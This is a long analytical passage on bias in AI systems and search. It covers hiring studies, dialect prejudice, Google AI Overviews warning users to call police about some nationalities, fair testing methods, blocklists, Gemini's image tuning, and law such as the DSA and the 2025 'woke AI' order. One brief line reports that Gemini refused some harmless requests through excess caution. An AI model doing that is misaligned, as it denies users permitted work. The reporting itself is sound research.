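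In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs and swapped the men's and women's names between them. The models picked the woman about 57 percent of the time. They also tended to pick whichever applicant came first in the request, which is also unfair but unrelated to social groups.

By Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a systematic preference for women over equally qualified men is as much a bias as the reverse. An employer who wanted to favor women to make up for discrimination elsewhere would have to adopt that policy openly, and many could not do so lawfully. Nobody has shown exactly what causes the models' preference. Training on human preferences is the most likely explanation, since web text alone would be expected to make them favor men.

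These results are compatible with the ones about dialect. A name or a line about a Black students' association is a recognisable sign of race, and developers have worked hard on how models respond to such signs. Features of African American English in a covering letter are a different kind of clue. The same model could rate an applicant higher for her name and lower for her grammar, and an average over many applicants might then show no bias.

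The bias tests that developers publish are open to the same criticism. A common one, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a situation involving people from two groups and asks which of them did something bad. In half of the questions the description doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right. That result matters because a model that guessed "the Black man" would be dangerous. But the questions name the groups openly, and Hofmann's results suggest that a well-trained model is most likely to behave well when they do. A good score is therefore weak evidence about how a model responds to dialect, what it writes in invented résumés, or what kind of person it describes by default.

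### How much of Noble's argument carries over

Noble's claim that new technology can repeat old stereotypes applies to language models at least as well as to search. Her link between a page of search results and the Jezebel stereotype depended on her interpretation of both. Hofmann and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's adjectives and those Americans chose to describe Black people in 1933, and found more overlap than chance would produce.

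Her complaint about defaults also applies to Google's image generator. Someone who asks it for "a person" will probably get a white woman, so anyone who wants a picture of a Black woman has to say so. In 2011 the extra work fell on people who searched for "black girls" and didn't want pornography. The generator's default does milder harm, because it leaves people out rather than demeaning them.

Language models are opaque in different ways from search engines, but not much less opaque overall. OpenAI never said which pictures it used to train DALL·E 3, and it limited access to GPT-4's probabilities so much that Hofmann's team had to change its method. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has released, and measure the probability it assigns to every word. Abdullah and Orji tested ten such models. Outsiders never had that kind of access to Google's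 ranking. Still, the numbers are hard to interpret, and even a developer can't look up where a model stores its associations with a dialect.

Other parts of Noble's argument fit language models less well. None of these studies supports a role for advertisers. Whether a commercial system favours the groups that already have the most power depends on the model, the task and how clearly the request signals somebody's race or gender, although a reader of Noble might assume that it will.

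The mirror defence loses the most force. Google could say, with some justification, that a page ranked first because searchers clicked on it. A developer that rewrites "a doctor" as a South Asian woman has decided what people should see. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents describing the values and behaviour they want their models to have, and train the models to follow them. These companies may have chosen well, and a model that refuses to call Black people lazy is better than one that doesn't, but they can't also say that their models only reflect the internet.

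Language models' prejudice against African American English seems to be left over from the web text they were trained on, and developers can still truthfully say that nobody chose it. That excuse has been weaker since August 2024, when Hofmann and colleagues published their results in *Nature* along with a method for detecting the prejudice. A developer that trains a model to be fair when someone mentions race, but doesn't check how it treats speakers of African American English when race isn't mentioned, has now chosen to leave the second case untested.

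## What changes when the search engine writes the answer itself?

Google now puts text written by a language model at the top of many results pages, so a single answer can reflect the biases of both search and language models. These AI Overviews appear automatically, even on school-issued laptops. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, notes that users can scroll past them but can't turn them off. Google also offers AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions as they would with a chatbot.

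### How the answer is made

Suppose a parent searches for "summer programmes for Black girls in Illinois". To produce an AI Overview, Google's software has to interpret the query, retrieve pages, write a summary and pass it through filters. Bias can enter at any of these stages.

The software first determines whether to write an answer and what the person wants. The parent's query is easy to interpret, but a bare phrase can be difficult. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, described overviews that made friendly remarks instead of summarising the search results. One user typed "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to treat the phrase as flirting. If the software treats a phrase about one group as a call for help and the same phrase about another group as small talk, the answer is biased before the software retrieves any pages.

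When a model bases its answer on retrieved pages, the weaknesses of search ranking affect the answer too. The Illinois youth club's site is slow and has few links to it, so the model may not receive it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found that the overviews shown above the search results also drew on sources outside the first page.

For some queries, the search engine can retrieve hardly anything useful. Google (2024) blamed some early mistakes on "data voids", subjects on which few good pages exist. In one case the overview relied on satire that a geological software company had republished. In others it repeated joke advice from discussion forums, such as using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Few people have written seriously about what to do when alone with a Norwegian, so a model answering that query probably relies more on associations from its training.

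The model then determines what the answer includes, what comes first and what tone it takes. It can also add claims that aren't in the retrieved pages. The audit found that 11 percent of the claims in the overviews lacked support. Checking claims against sources can catch these, but it doesn't establish whether an answer should open with a welcome or a warning.

Google also checks whether its answers and links are accurate, according to its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Safety filters can block an answer or add an emergency number when a query suggests danger. This may help someone who is in danger, but the filter is biased if the name of an ethnic group makes it more likely to react.

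A reader sees only the finished answer, so a screenshot of an AI Overview can't show which part of the system caused a problem, just as Noble's screenshots couldn't.

### "I'm alone with"

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's advice to people who said they were alone with someone varied greatly with the group that person belonged to. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this for the technology site Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the AI Overview advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. The answer included the caveat that being alone with someone was a concern only if the user felt threatened, but then repeated the advice to call for help or leave. The same search with "an Indian" also produced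 a warning. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), the advice for a Briton was to offer tea and remark on the weather.

On Thursday, 20 August, Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, saw an Instagram post about the search "am alone with a muslim". He tried it himself and got the same kind of warning, but replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce one. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (Mitra, 2026), he noted that other people had reported warnings for other religions. He thought the results almost certainly varied with the place, the time and the user. Google might also be sampling from several possible answers instead of always giving the most likely one, in which case the same person could get different advice from the same search.

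Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* described screenshots that compared the answer to the query about a Muslim with the answer to one about an Israeli. The answer about a Muslim included advice to leave or call 911 if users felt unsafe, and to treat the person with "standard human respect". The other answer described an Israeli as an individual like anyone else.

The same day, Google replied on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said results could vary widely between searches and that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. Shopifreaks reported that the answers about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, but a search about someone from the American city of Virginia Beach still drew the warning.

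Three days after Google's reply, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches in French. When the search was about an Italian, the AI Overview recommended enjoying the Italian charm and trusting your intuition if you felt unsafe. When it was about an Algerian, the answer gave the numbers for the police and for emergency text messages by its second sentence. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) quotes both answers. Both mentioned safety, but the warning was more prominent and urgent in the answer about an Algerian.

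Saliou then tested three chatbots for the French technology outlet Next: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude needed a question before they gave a comparable answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about which company's chatbot is most biased, but they suggest that the problem is not only a fault in Google's safety flag.

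By 26 August, HuffPost found that its earlier searches no longer produced the same results. Google's software now asked for more context or answered in general terms. That day and the next, the Italian fact-checking outlet Facta tried about 45 nationalities in Italian, as well as some religions and skin colours. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reported these results:

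| Person named in the search | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian | The same warning each time, with numbers for the emergency services and a helpline for violence and stalking |
| Israeli | Nationality doesn't determine a person's character |
| German or Norwegian | Advice to be open |
| Chinese | Advice to communicate openly and respectfully |
| Indian | A request for more context |
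| Christian or white | A warning |
| Muslim or Black | No warning |

The last two rows support Google's statement that the warnings affected more than one group. They also show the opposite of what Mitra found for Muslims and Christians in English a few days earlier. Google may have fixed the searches that drew the most complaints and missed others, as it seems to have done with its Keyword Planner in 2020. Differences between languages or ordinary variation could also explain the reversal.

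Facta also reversed the sexes, searching as a man alone with a woman. The answers described this as dangerous only when the woman was Albanian. Men and women face different risks, so a difference between the sexes isn't necessarily unfair. But those different risks can't explain why a woman got a warning about being alone with an Algerian man but not with a Norwegian man.

Reports of such answers continued into the autumn. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described Russian-language searches that produced friendly suggestions for a Belarusian but warnings for an Avar, a member of a North Caucasus ethnic group. The answer for an Uzbek had changed in late September from a warning to remarks about hospitality. Life.ru is a tabloid that receives Russian state funding, so its report is weaker evidence than Facta's test. If the report is accurate, Google had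 corrected the answers for some groups but not others more than a month after it promised improvements.

### What a fair test needs

These warnings could all be accurate, since anyone in danger should leave or call for help, whoever they are with. Every sentence in the answer about an Algerian could therefore pass an accuracy check, because the bias appears only when someone compares that answer with the one about an Italian.

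However, comparing one search for each group isn't enough to show bias. Suppose searches about any group produce a warning 30 percent of the time, at random. Someone who searches once for an Italian and once for an Algerian then has a 21 percent chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a warning only for the Algerian. If ten people try this, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one of them gets that result. That person has a shocking pair of screenshots to post, and the others probably post nothing.

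Repeating the searches reduces this problem. With 50 runs for each group and the same 30 percent rate, chance would produce a gap of more than about 18 percentage points only about one time in 20. A researcher who compared 45 nationalities with a control would still expect about two gaps that large by chance, so any surprising result would need to be checked with a second round of searches.

The control matters because the phrase itself may set off the safety advice. "I'm alone with a friend" would show how often the system gives a warning when the query doesn't name a group. These invented warning rates show why that helps:

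| What is happening | "a friend" | "a Norwegian" | "an Algerian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase sets off the warning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The word "Algerian" adds the warning | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| The word "Norwegian" removes the warning | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The first column is needed to tell the last two cases apart. Both treat Algerians worse than Norwegians, but engineers would need to fix different things in each. The warning about Virginia Beach suggests that the third case is possible. The system may have reacted to "alone" by default, as Google said, and dropped the warning when it generated something pleasant about the nationality. The bias would then be less hostile in origin, but Algerians would still get a warning that Norwegians wouldn't.

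"A friend" isn't perfectly neutral either, since people usually trust their friends. "Someone", "a colleague" and "a person from Virginia Beach" would be useful extra controls. The rest of the sentence also has to stay the same. In French and Italian, unlike in English, the form of "alone" shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, so a test across languages could mistake an effect of gender for one of nationality.

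Timing also makes these answers difficult to test. Islam Channel reported that Google's later answer called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal" and mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. The controversy had become part of the material available to the system, so a test in September would not measure the same thing as the August searches.

The published tests are less controlled than this, but together they are stronger evidence than any one screenshot. Several newsrooms, working in different languages, found warnings for African, Arab or South Asian people and friendlier advice for Western Europeans. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports another test, by the German broadcaster DW, which found warnings for Indian, Colombian and South African men. Chance is unlikely to explain all of these results. It is still unknown how often an ordinary user would have seen such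 a warning.

### One answer in place of ten links

On the results page Noble saved in 2011, a reader who didn't want pornography could see three blogs about Black women's lives without searching again. An AI Overview merges several pages into one text, which makes it harder to notice what was left out. The links are still there, but fewer people use them. In a study of American users' browsing in March 2025, Pew Research Center found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of the pages that had one. The gap between 8 and 15 percent may come partly from the kinds of questions that bring up a summary, since a simple factual query may need no click.

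A written answer, such as an instruction to call the police, also seems to come from Google itself. When Google lists a racist page, a sceptical reader can check who published it. Readers may therefore trust a written answer more than a link, though the surveys of trust in search predate AI Overviews.

Writing the answer can also have advantages, because a good summary can explain why a hateful claim is false, which a list of links can't. When HuffPost's reporters tried "I am alone with a Haitian", they got a reply that nationality didn't change the fact that they were simply with another person. A search for "black girls" could produce a short explanation of several things the phrase might refer to, which would serve more people than the results page Noble got.

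Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, examined AI Overviews about conspiracy theories. On the theory that planners want "15-minute cities" to control people, 12.5 percent of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers also found faults in the ordinary ranked lists, so removing the overviews wouldn't by itself give readers reliable information.

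The change in authorship matters most for the mirror defence. In July 2026, users complained that Google gave different answers when asked whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor and whether it was acceptable to want only a Black doctor. Google blamed the websites its answer had drawn on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). The pages available on the two questions may well have differed, but Google's system chose the pages and its model wrote the summary. Search Engine Roundtable also pointed out that Google was then trying to claim copyright in its search results, including AI Overviews. That claim is hard to reconcile with holding others responsible for what the overviews say.

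In 2011 Google could name the pornographic site that had published each offensive page in its search results, but nobody has identified a web page behind the AI answer that told women to call the police about Algerians. Two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026).

### The case against replacing search

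Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made the best-known case against this change in *Situating Search* (2022), before Google introduced AI Overviews. They were responding to *Rethinking Search* (2021), in which Donald Metzler and three colleagues at Google proposed replacing the usual index and ranking with a single language model that would answer questions as an expert might.

Shah and Bender objected, in part, that a language model produces plausible sequences of words without understanding them. It can therefore write something false as fluently as something true, and if the answer comes from the model's internal numbers, the reader has no source to check. Metzler and his colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They called the language models of the time dilettantes that tended to make things up and could not justify what they wrote by citing documents, and they wanted future systems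 to overcome these faults.

Shah and Bender's other argument would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. People often begin a search without knowing exactly what they want. They look at several pages, learn the subject's vocabulary, notice that sources disagree and change their question. Shah and Bender argued that a system that removes these steps for convenience makes it harder to verify information, learn how to judge sources and make chance discoveries.

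The main reply to the first objection is that Google's AI Overviews, unlike the system critics feared, retrieve pages and link to them, so readers can check a claim. This is an improvement over a model answering from its training data alone, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because about one claim in nine lacks support and few people follow the links.

It is harder to say how far AI search has addressed the second argument. Someone who wants to know a shop's opening hours gains little by reading ten pages. AI Mode also lets people ask for other viewpoints or challenge an answer, so it mostly changes the interaction rather than removing it. But people have to know something is missing before they can ask for it. A girl searching for information about people like herself might learn from an unexpected blog that the first result gave a distorted picture, but she may never find that blog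 if a single answer satisfies her.

The August case shows a problem beyond Shah and Bender's worry about sources. More accurate citations would have done little to fix the searches about Algerians, because the unfairness lay in which people got safety advice, not in whether the advice was true.

### Noble's commercial argument

Noble has continued to connect new technology with older forms of power. In *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, a September interview with Noble, Harriot (2026) asks whether artificial intelligence is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism. Harriot summarizes Noble's answer as that people might not have to choose, which fits the argument of *Algorithms of Oppression*.

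Advertising gives Noble a reason to extend the commercial part of her argument to AI search. Google began placing advertisements in AI Overviews for American mobile users in October 2024, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found Google's advertisements on the same pages as overviews. But, as with her 2011 page, an advertisement beside a result doesn't show that the advertiser influenced it. Advertising is also a poor explanation for the August warnings, since no advertiser had an obvious interest in telling people to call the police.

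Brin and Page's worry about subtle favours applies more to written answers than to lists of links, because outsiders have no ranking to track. A search company could favour an advertiser by mentioning its product first, describing a rival less warmly or leaving out a drawback. An auditor would have to compare many versions of the answer to detect this, and natural variation between searches would make a small favour hard to find.

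The more general incentive Noble described, to build whatever earns money and neglect what doesn't, applies more easily to answers that Google writes itself. An answer that keeps people on Google's page gives Google more chances to show them advertisements, while the sites that supplied the information may lose visitors. Google could, for example, use the Illinois youth club's page to answer the parent's question, and the parent might never visit the site. The club would then lose a reader even if the answer represented Black girls well.

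## What has been tried to fix it, and can neutrality be required by law?

Companies have usually dealt with demeaning results one at a time, by blocking words, changing rankings or altering who appears in generated pictures. Noble wants different institutions. Governments have tried imposing duties, encouraging competition and, since 2025, demanding neutrality outright.

### Blocking

In mid-2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which labels pictures so people can search them, had labelled him and a Black friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), and promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In the meantime it blocked the "gorilla" label. By 2018 it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", a spokesperson confirmed in a Wired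 report kept in the AI Incident Database.

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes searches of 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app also failed to find most primates, though both apps recognised lemurs. This appears to be the latest published test, so it isn't clear whether the block is still in place.

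Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the company had trained the software on too few pictures of Black people and had asked too few staff to try it before release. Training on more varied pictures would have addressed the first problem, but the block only stopped the app from showing one of its results.

There is still a good case for the block. Margaret Mitchell, who later co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported removing the label, at least for a time, because few people need to search for gorillas and a mistake does serious harm. The scale of the service strengthens her argument, because no realistic improvement in accuracy gives the same assurance as removing the label. If the app sorted 100 billion pictures of people and mislabeled only one in a billion this way, it would still insult about 100 people.

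One drawback of blocking words was that outsiders could no longer tell whether the recognition had improved. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but feared that a mistake would damage their reputations. The same confusion can also appear under words that haven't been blocked. During internal tests of Google's Nest security camera, the software mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the problem before release. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, who was Black, with his wife's late dog. Blocking "dog" would be impractical because dogs are one of the things people most want to find.

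Blocks can also restrict the people they are supposed to protect. Advertisers on YouTube, which Google owns, can search for videos to advertise on, but Google blocks some search phrases. To the advertiser, a blocked phrase looks the same as one with no matching videos. But reporters at The Markup noticed that Google's servers returned an empty packet for a blocked phrase, while random letters returned labels with no videos under them.

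This let the reporters test two lists in November 2020. One had 86 hate terms, and the other had 62 terms about racial and social justice that the reporters had selected from 175 suggested by advocacy groups.

| List | Terms | Blocked or partly blocked in November 2020 | After The Markup contacted Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate terms | 86 | 28 | 83 |
| Social justice terms | 62 | 20 | 52 |

According to The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements*, Google had blocked "Black Lives Matter" but not "White lives matter", and "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion", as search terms for YouTube ad placements. Google then blocked the other term in each pair. It also blocked 32 more social justice terms, including "Black excellence" and "believe Black women", and did not explain why. These changes treated the paired terms more equally but left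 advertisers with fewer ways to find videos by Black and Muslim creators.

The matched pairs are better evidence than the totals, because the totals depend on which terms the reporters chose. The reporters did not establish that any creator lost money. Google said a second set of blocks applied to the videos themselves, but would not describe those blocks.

Many of the blocks were easy to get around. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* reports that Google blocked "white nationalist" but not "white nationalists". Yet it blocked every search containing the letters "sex", so it could build a stricter block when it wanted one.

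The new blocks returned the same data as random letters did, so anyone who repeats the test now can't distinguish a phrase Google has blocked from one that matches no videos. Google may have had another reason for the change, such as making the blocks harder for spammers to find, but outsiders can no longer use this method to check whether the next repair is fair.

### Re-ranking

Changing the order of results restricts users less than blocking pages does, since every page stays available. Google did this, or something similar, for "black girls" in 2012. The Markup reported that the company made no official statement about the change, so its cause is unclear. Engineers could have demoted particular sites, added a rule about pornography, or adjusted a ranking signal for other reasons. New pages and new clicks could also have changed the results without any action by engineers.

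If Google had changed the results for "black girls" through a general rule about pornography, the results for Latina and Asian girls should have improved at the same time. Noble found that they hadn't. This is some evidence that Google made a narrower fix, or that the pages and clicks for that one phrase changed.

If Google had stated a rule, people could have checked whether results for other groups followed it and complained about exceptions, and the owners of demoted sites could have objected. Without one, people like Noble had to find each remaining case themselves. Google's Keyword Planner kept associating Black girls with pornography until reporters came across it in July 2020.

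### Deliberate diversity

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. Users soon got pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform and of American founders who weren't white. Google switched the feature off within about three weeks.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave Google's explanation. Google's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests "that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

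A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's race open, so the software has to fill it in, and producing a varied set of pictures is a reasonable way to do that. A request for "a white veterinarian" states the race, and one for "a German soldier in 1943" largely determines it through historical context, which the software has to take into account. Google's tuning treated requests like the one for the soldier as if they left race open. The failure therefore supports adding exceptions for such requests, but it does not by itself show that software should stop varying the people in open requests. Designers still have to choose a baseline for requests such as "an American chief executive."

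Raghavan doesn't say what instructions the model received or how staff had tested them, but he does concede that somebody at Google decided who should appear, which rules out the mirror defence. The newer Gemini image model that Balestrio tested drew no Black or Asian faces for requests such as "a person". Google may have dropped the tuning after the scandal, or the newer model may differ for unrelated reasons. If Google did drop it, it replaced a conspicuous error with one that users are much less likely to notice, because a single picture of a white woman looks ordinary.

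### Noble's alternatives

Noble thinks such repairs still let an advertising company decide what needs repair. In the last chapters of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she calls for publicly funded, non-commercial search and for regulation of commercial search engines. She wants librarians and other information professionals to help build the alternatives, and she thinks people who design technology for the public should study the history of marginalised groups.

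Noble also proposes replacing the ranked list of search results with a page arranged by colour, with pornography in red, business in green and entertainment in orange. People could then see what kinds of material the web contained and go straight to the kind they wanted.

This would work rather well for the search "black girls". The parent and the person looking for pornography could use the same page without adding a word, and no site would appear at the top as the best answer. But somebody would have to sort the pages into colours. Advice on contraception for teenagers might go under health or, with a poor filter, under red. Google's crude rule about the letters "sex" would cause that sort of mistake. Each colour could also contain thousands of pages, which would still have to be ranked.

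Noble's design moves some of the judgement from the ranking to the categories. That would still be an improvement, because readers can't see the weight Google gives to a link, but they can see a category and argue about it, as librarians eventually did about insulting subject headings.

Public ownership raises the harder question of who would decide how pages are ranked. Without advertising, a search engine's operator would have no financial reason to favour advertisers or neglect queries that earn nothing. But the links and clicks used to measure popularity would stay the same, so a public engine that ranked pages by popularity might well have returned the same results in 2011.

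The managers of a public search engine would need some other rule for ranking results, and they would have no neutral way to choose one either. If ministers choose, the ranking may change after each election. An independent board like those that run public broadcasters would be better protected from ministers but harder for voters to correct. If the public votes on the rules, Black girls would again be outnumbered, and most of them would be too young to vote. Librarians' professional duty to serve everyone is an advantage over a company's duty to its shareholders, but it hasn't kept prejudice out of library catalogues.

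A more promising arrangement would have the public pay for the crawling and the index, which are expensive, and let universities, libraries, companies and community groups each rank the pages in their own way. A school in Illinois could then use a ranking that librarians had designed for children, without everyone having to agree on a single best ranking. A European consortium has been building an open web index of this kind since 2022, with money from the European Union.

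Letting people choose their own rankings would help a girl who searches for herself at school. It would do less to change what others see when they look up girls like her, because they would choose their own rankings or, more often, keep the default on their phones. Choice least addresses Noble's concern for people affected by searches they never run.

### Duties, competition and liability

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is the closest existing law to the regulation Noble asked for. It imposes extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and in April 2023 the European Commission placed Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in this group.

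At least once a year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. These include harm to human dignity, to children's rights and to freedom from discrimination, so a page that demeans Black girls could count as one. The companies must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, such as changing their algorithms. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties also cover AI-generated answers in search. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling the risks of generative AI in their search engines.

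The Act doesn't require neutral results or define what a good page would contain, so most of Grimmelmann's objections don't apply. The company stays free to rank results but has to justify what it does. This approach also leaves the company to describe its own risks first, and it may not think to look up "Algerian" or "black girls". One bad phrase among billions might not count as a systemic risk anyway, unless somebody shows that it is part of a pattern.

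The most useful part of the Act for that purpose may be its rule on data access. Researchers approved by a national regulator can demand internal data from the company to study systemic risks in the Union. In principle, they could ask for the click records behind a demeaning page of search results. The company can object on grounds such as trade secrets or security, so access will depend on how firmly regulators enforce the rule.

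Legal action in the United States has targeted Google's market power instead. In September 2025 the court that had found Google to be an illegal monopolist rejected the government's request to make it sell its Chrome browser. The court barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share parts of its index and some of its data about users' behaviour with qualifying competitors. Google could still pay other companies to make its search engine the default under non-exclusive deals. Google appealed against the order to share data.

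These remedies concern who can compete, and the court didn't consider whether the search results were fair. They might still help indirectly, because a competitor with better data could offer different results. But a competitor that learns from Google's click records would also learn any bias in them. If most people who typed "black girls" clicked on pornography, a rival that learned from those clicks would show pornography too.

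Lawsuits are another possible source of pressure. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protects Google when it lists another person's defamatory page, but it doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

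It is hard to say whether that wording covers an AI Overview. Google can argue that its model condenses other people's pages, and a federal appeals court held in 2016 that Section 230 protected it when its software shortened a page into a misleading snippet. But a snippet repeats words from the page, while a model writes new sentences and sometimes adds claims that no page contains. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that such content goes beyond picking and choosing other people's material and would not be protected. The Court decided that case without interpreting the statute. The argument against protection seems stronger when the model adds claims than when it closely paraphrases a source.

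Whether Section 230 protects Google from lawsuits over AI Overviews matters a good deal to a person or business falsely accused of a crime in one, but much less to the groups in Noble's cases. American defamation law protects identifiable people, and advice to call the police about "an Algerian" doesn't identify anyone. Even if Section 230 didn't protect Google, an Algerian man hurt by that advice would struggle to find a law to sue under.

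A law that ordered private search engines to be neutral would also face First Amendment objections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to create what the state considers a better ideological balance. The case was about social media feeds, and the Court did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A company that says its rankings only reflect users' behavior may therefore weaken its own free-speech claim.

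### The order against "woke AI"

A government has more freedom when it is the customer. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

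- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

The order's main evidence is a set of incidents. One model, plainly Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but not those of other groups. A third gave the answer that nobody should misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are fair examples of bad answers, and the first two are biased under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition if they happened systematically. Like Noble's examples, they don't show how common such answers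 were.

Noble's argument and the order share the premises that a model's answers reflect values and that the developer is responsible for those values. They differ on which values distort the truth. The order's definition of DEI includes "intersectionality" and "systemic racism", two ideas on which Noble's whole analysis depends. If the administration had applied that definition to a public search engine in 2025, *Algorithms of Oppression* might have been treated as a source of bias.

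The executive order has three weaknesses as a test of whether the law can define neutrality. The first is that it names one political tendency as its example of dogma, so the standard isn't neutral between the parties to the argument. Trump made this plainer at the signing when he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported.

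The two principles can also conflict. If one party denies that human activity is warming the planet, a truthful model has to contradict that party. A defender of the order could reply that accuracy is never partisan. That reply holds where the evidence is clear, but whether systemic racism exists is also partly a factual question, and the order classed the concept as ideology in advance.

The ban covers only judgements that developers "intentionally encode". A model that convicts speakers of African American English more often because of unintended patterns in its training text would not break that rule. A developer who intentionally adjusted the model to correct the prejudice, however, might have to show that the correction wasn't ideological. The order's idea of bias therefore resembles the intent-based view of racism that Noble rejects.

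Developers may, however, include such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, and the order directs officials to accept disclosure of a model's instructions, specifications or test results as compliance. In effect, a seller can meet the neutrality principle by being open about its values. This is more workable than requiring neutrality itself, and Noble could support it.

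### What happened to the requirement

Each stage of the purchasing process kept less of the order's language on neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo issued on 11 December, gave agencies their instructions. It repeats the second principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Sellers must supply at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to send complaints. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

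The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo doesn't forbid buying any particular model. Some agencies nevertheless wrote the principles into firm rules. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy covering its AI purchases and contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, had more trouble. It published a draft contract clause in March 2026 and substantially revised it by June after industry pushback, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting to parts of the revised draft. A trade group that represents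 Microsoft, OpenAI and others argued that language models give probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. It asked the GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts instead.

The GSA largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, in force from 19 October 2026, drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and almost every mention of the unbiased AI principles. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to stop using a model at any time.

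Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", the title of Will (2026). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the government to test models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could call a seller's content ideological simply because they didn't want to work with that seller.

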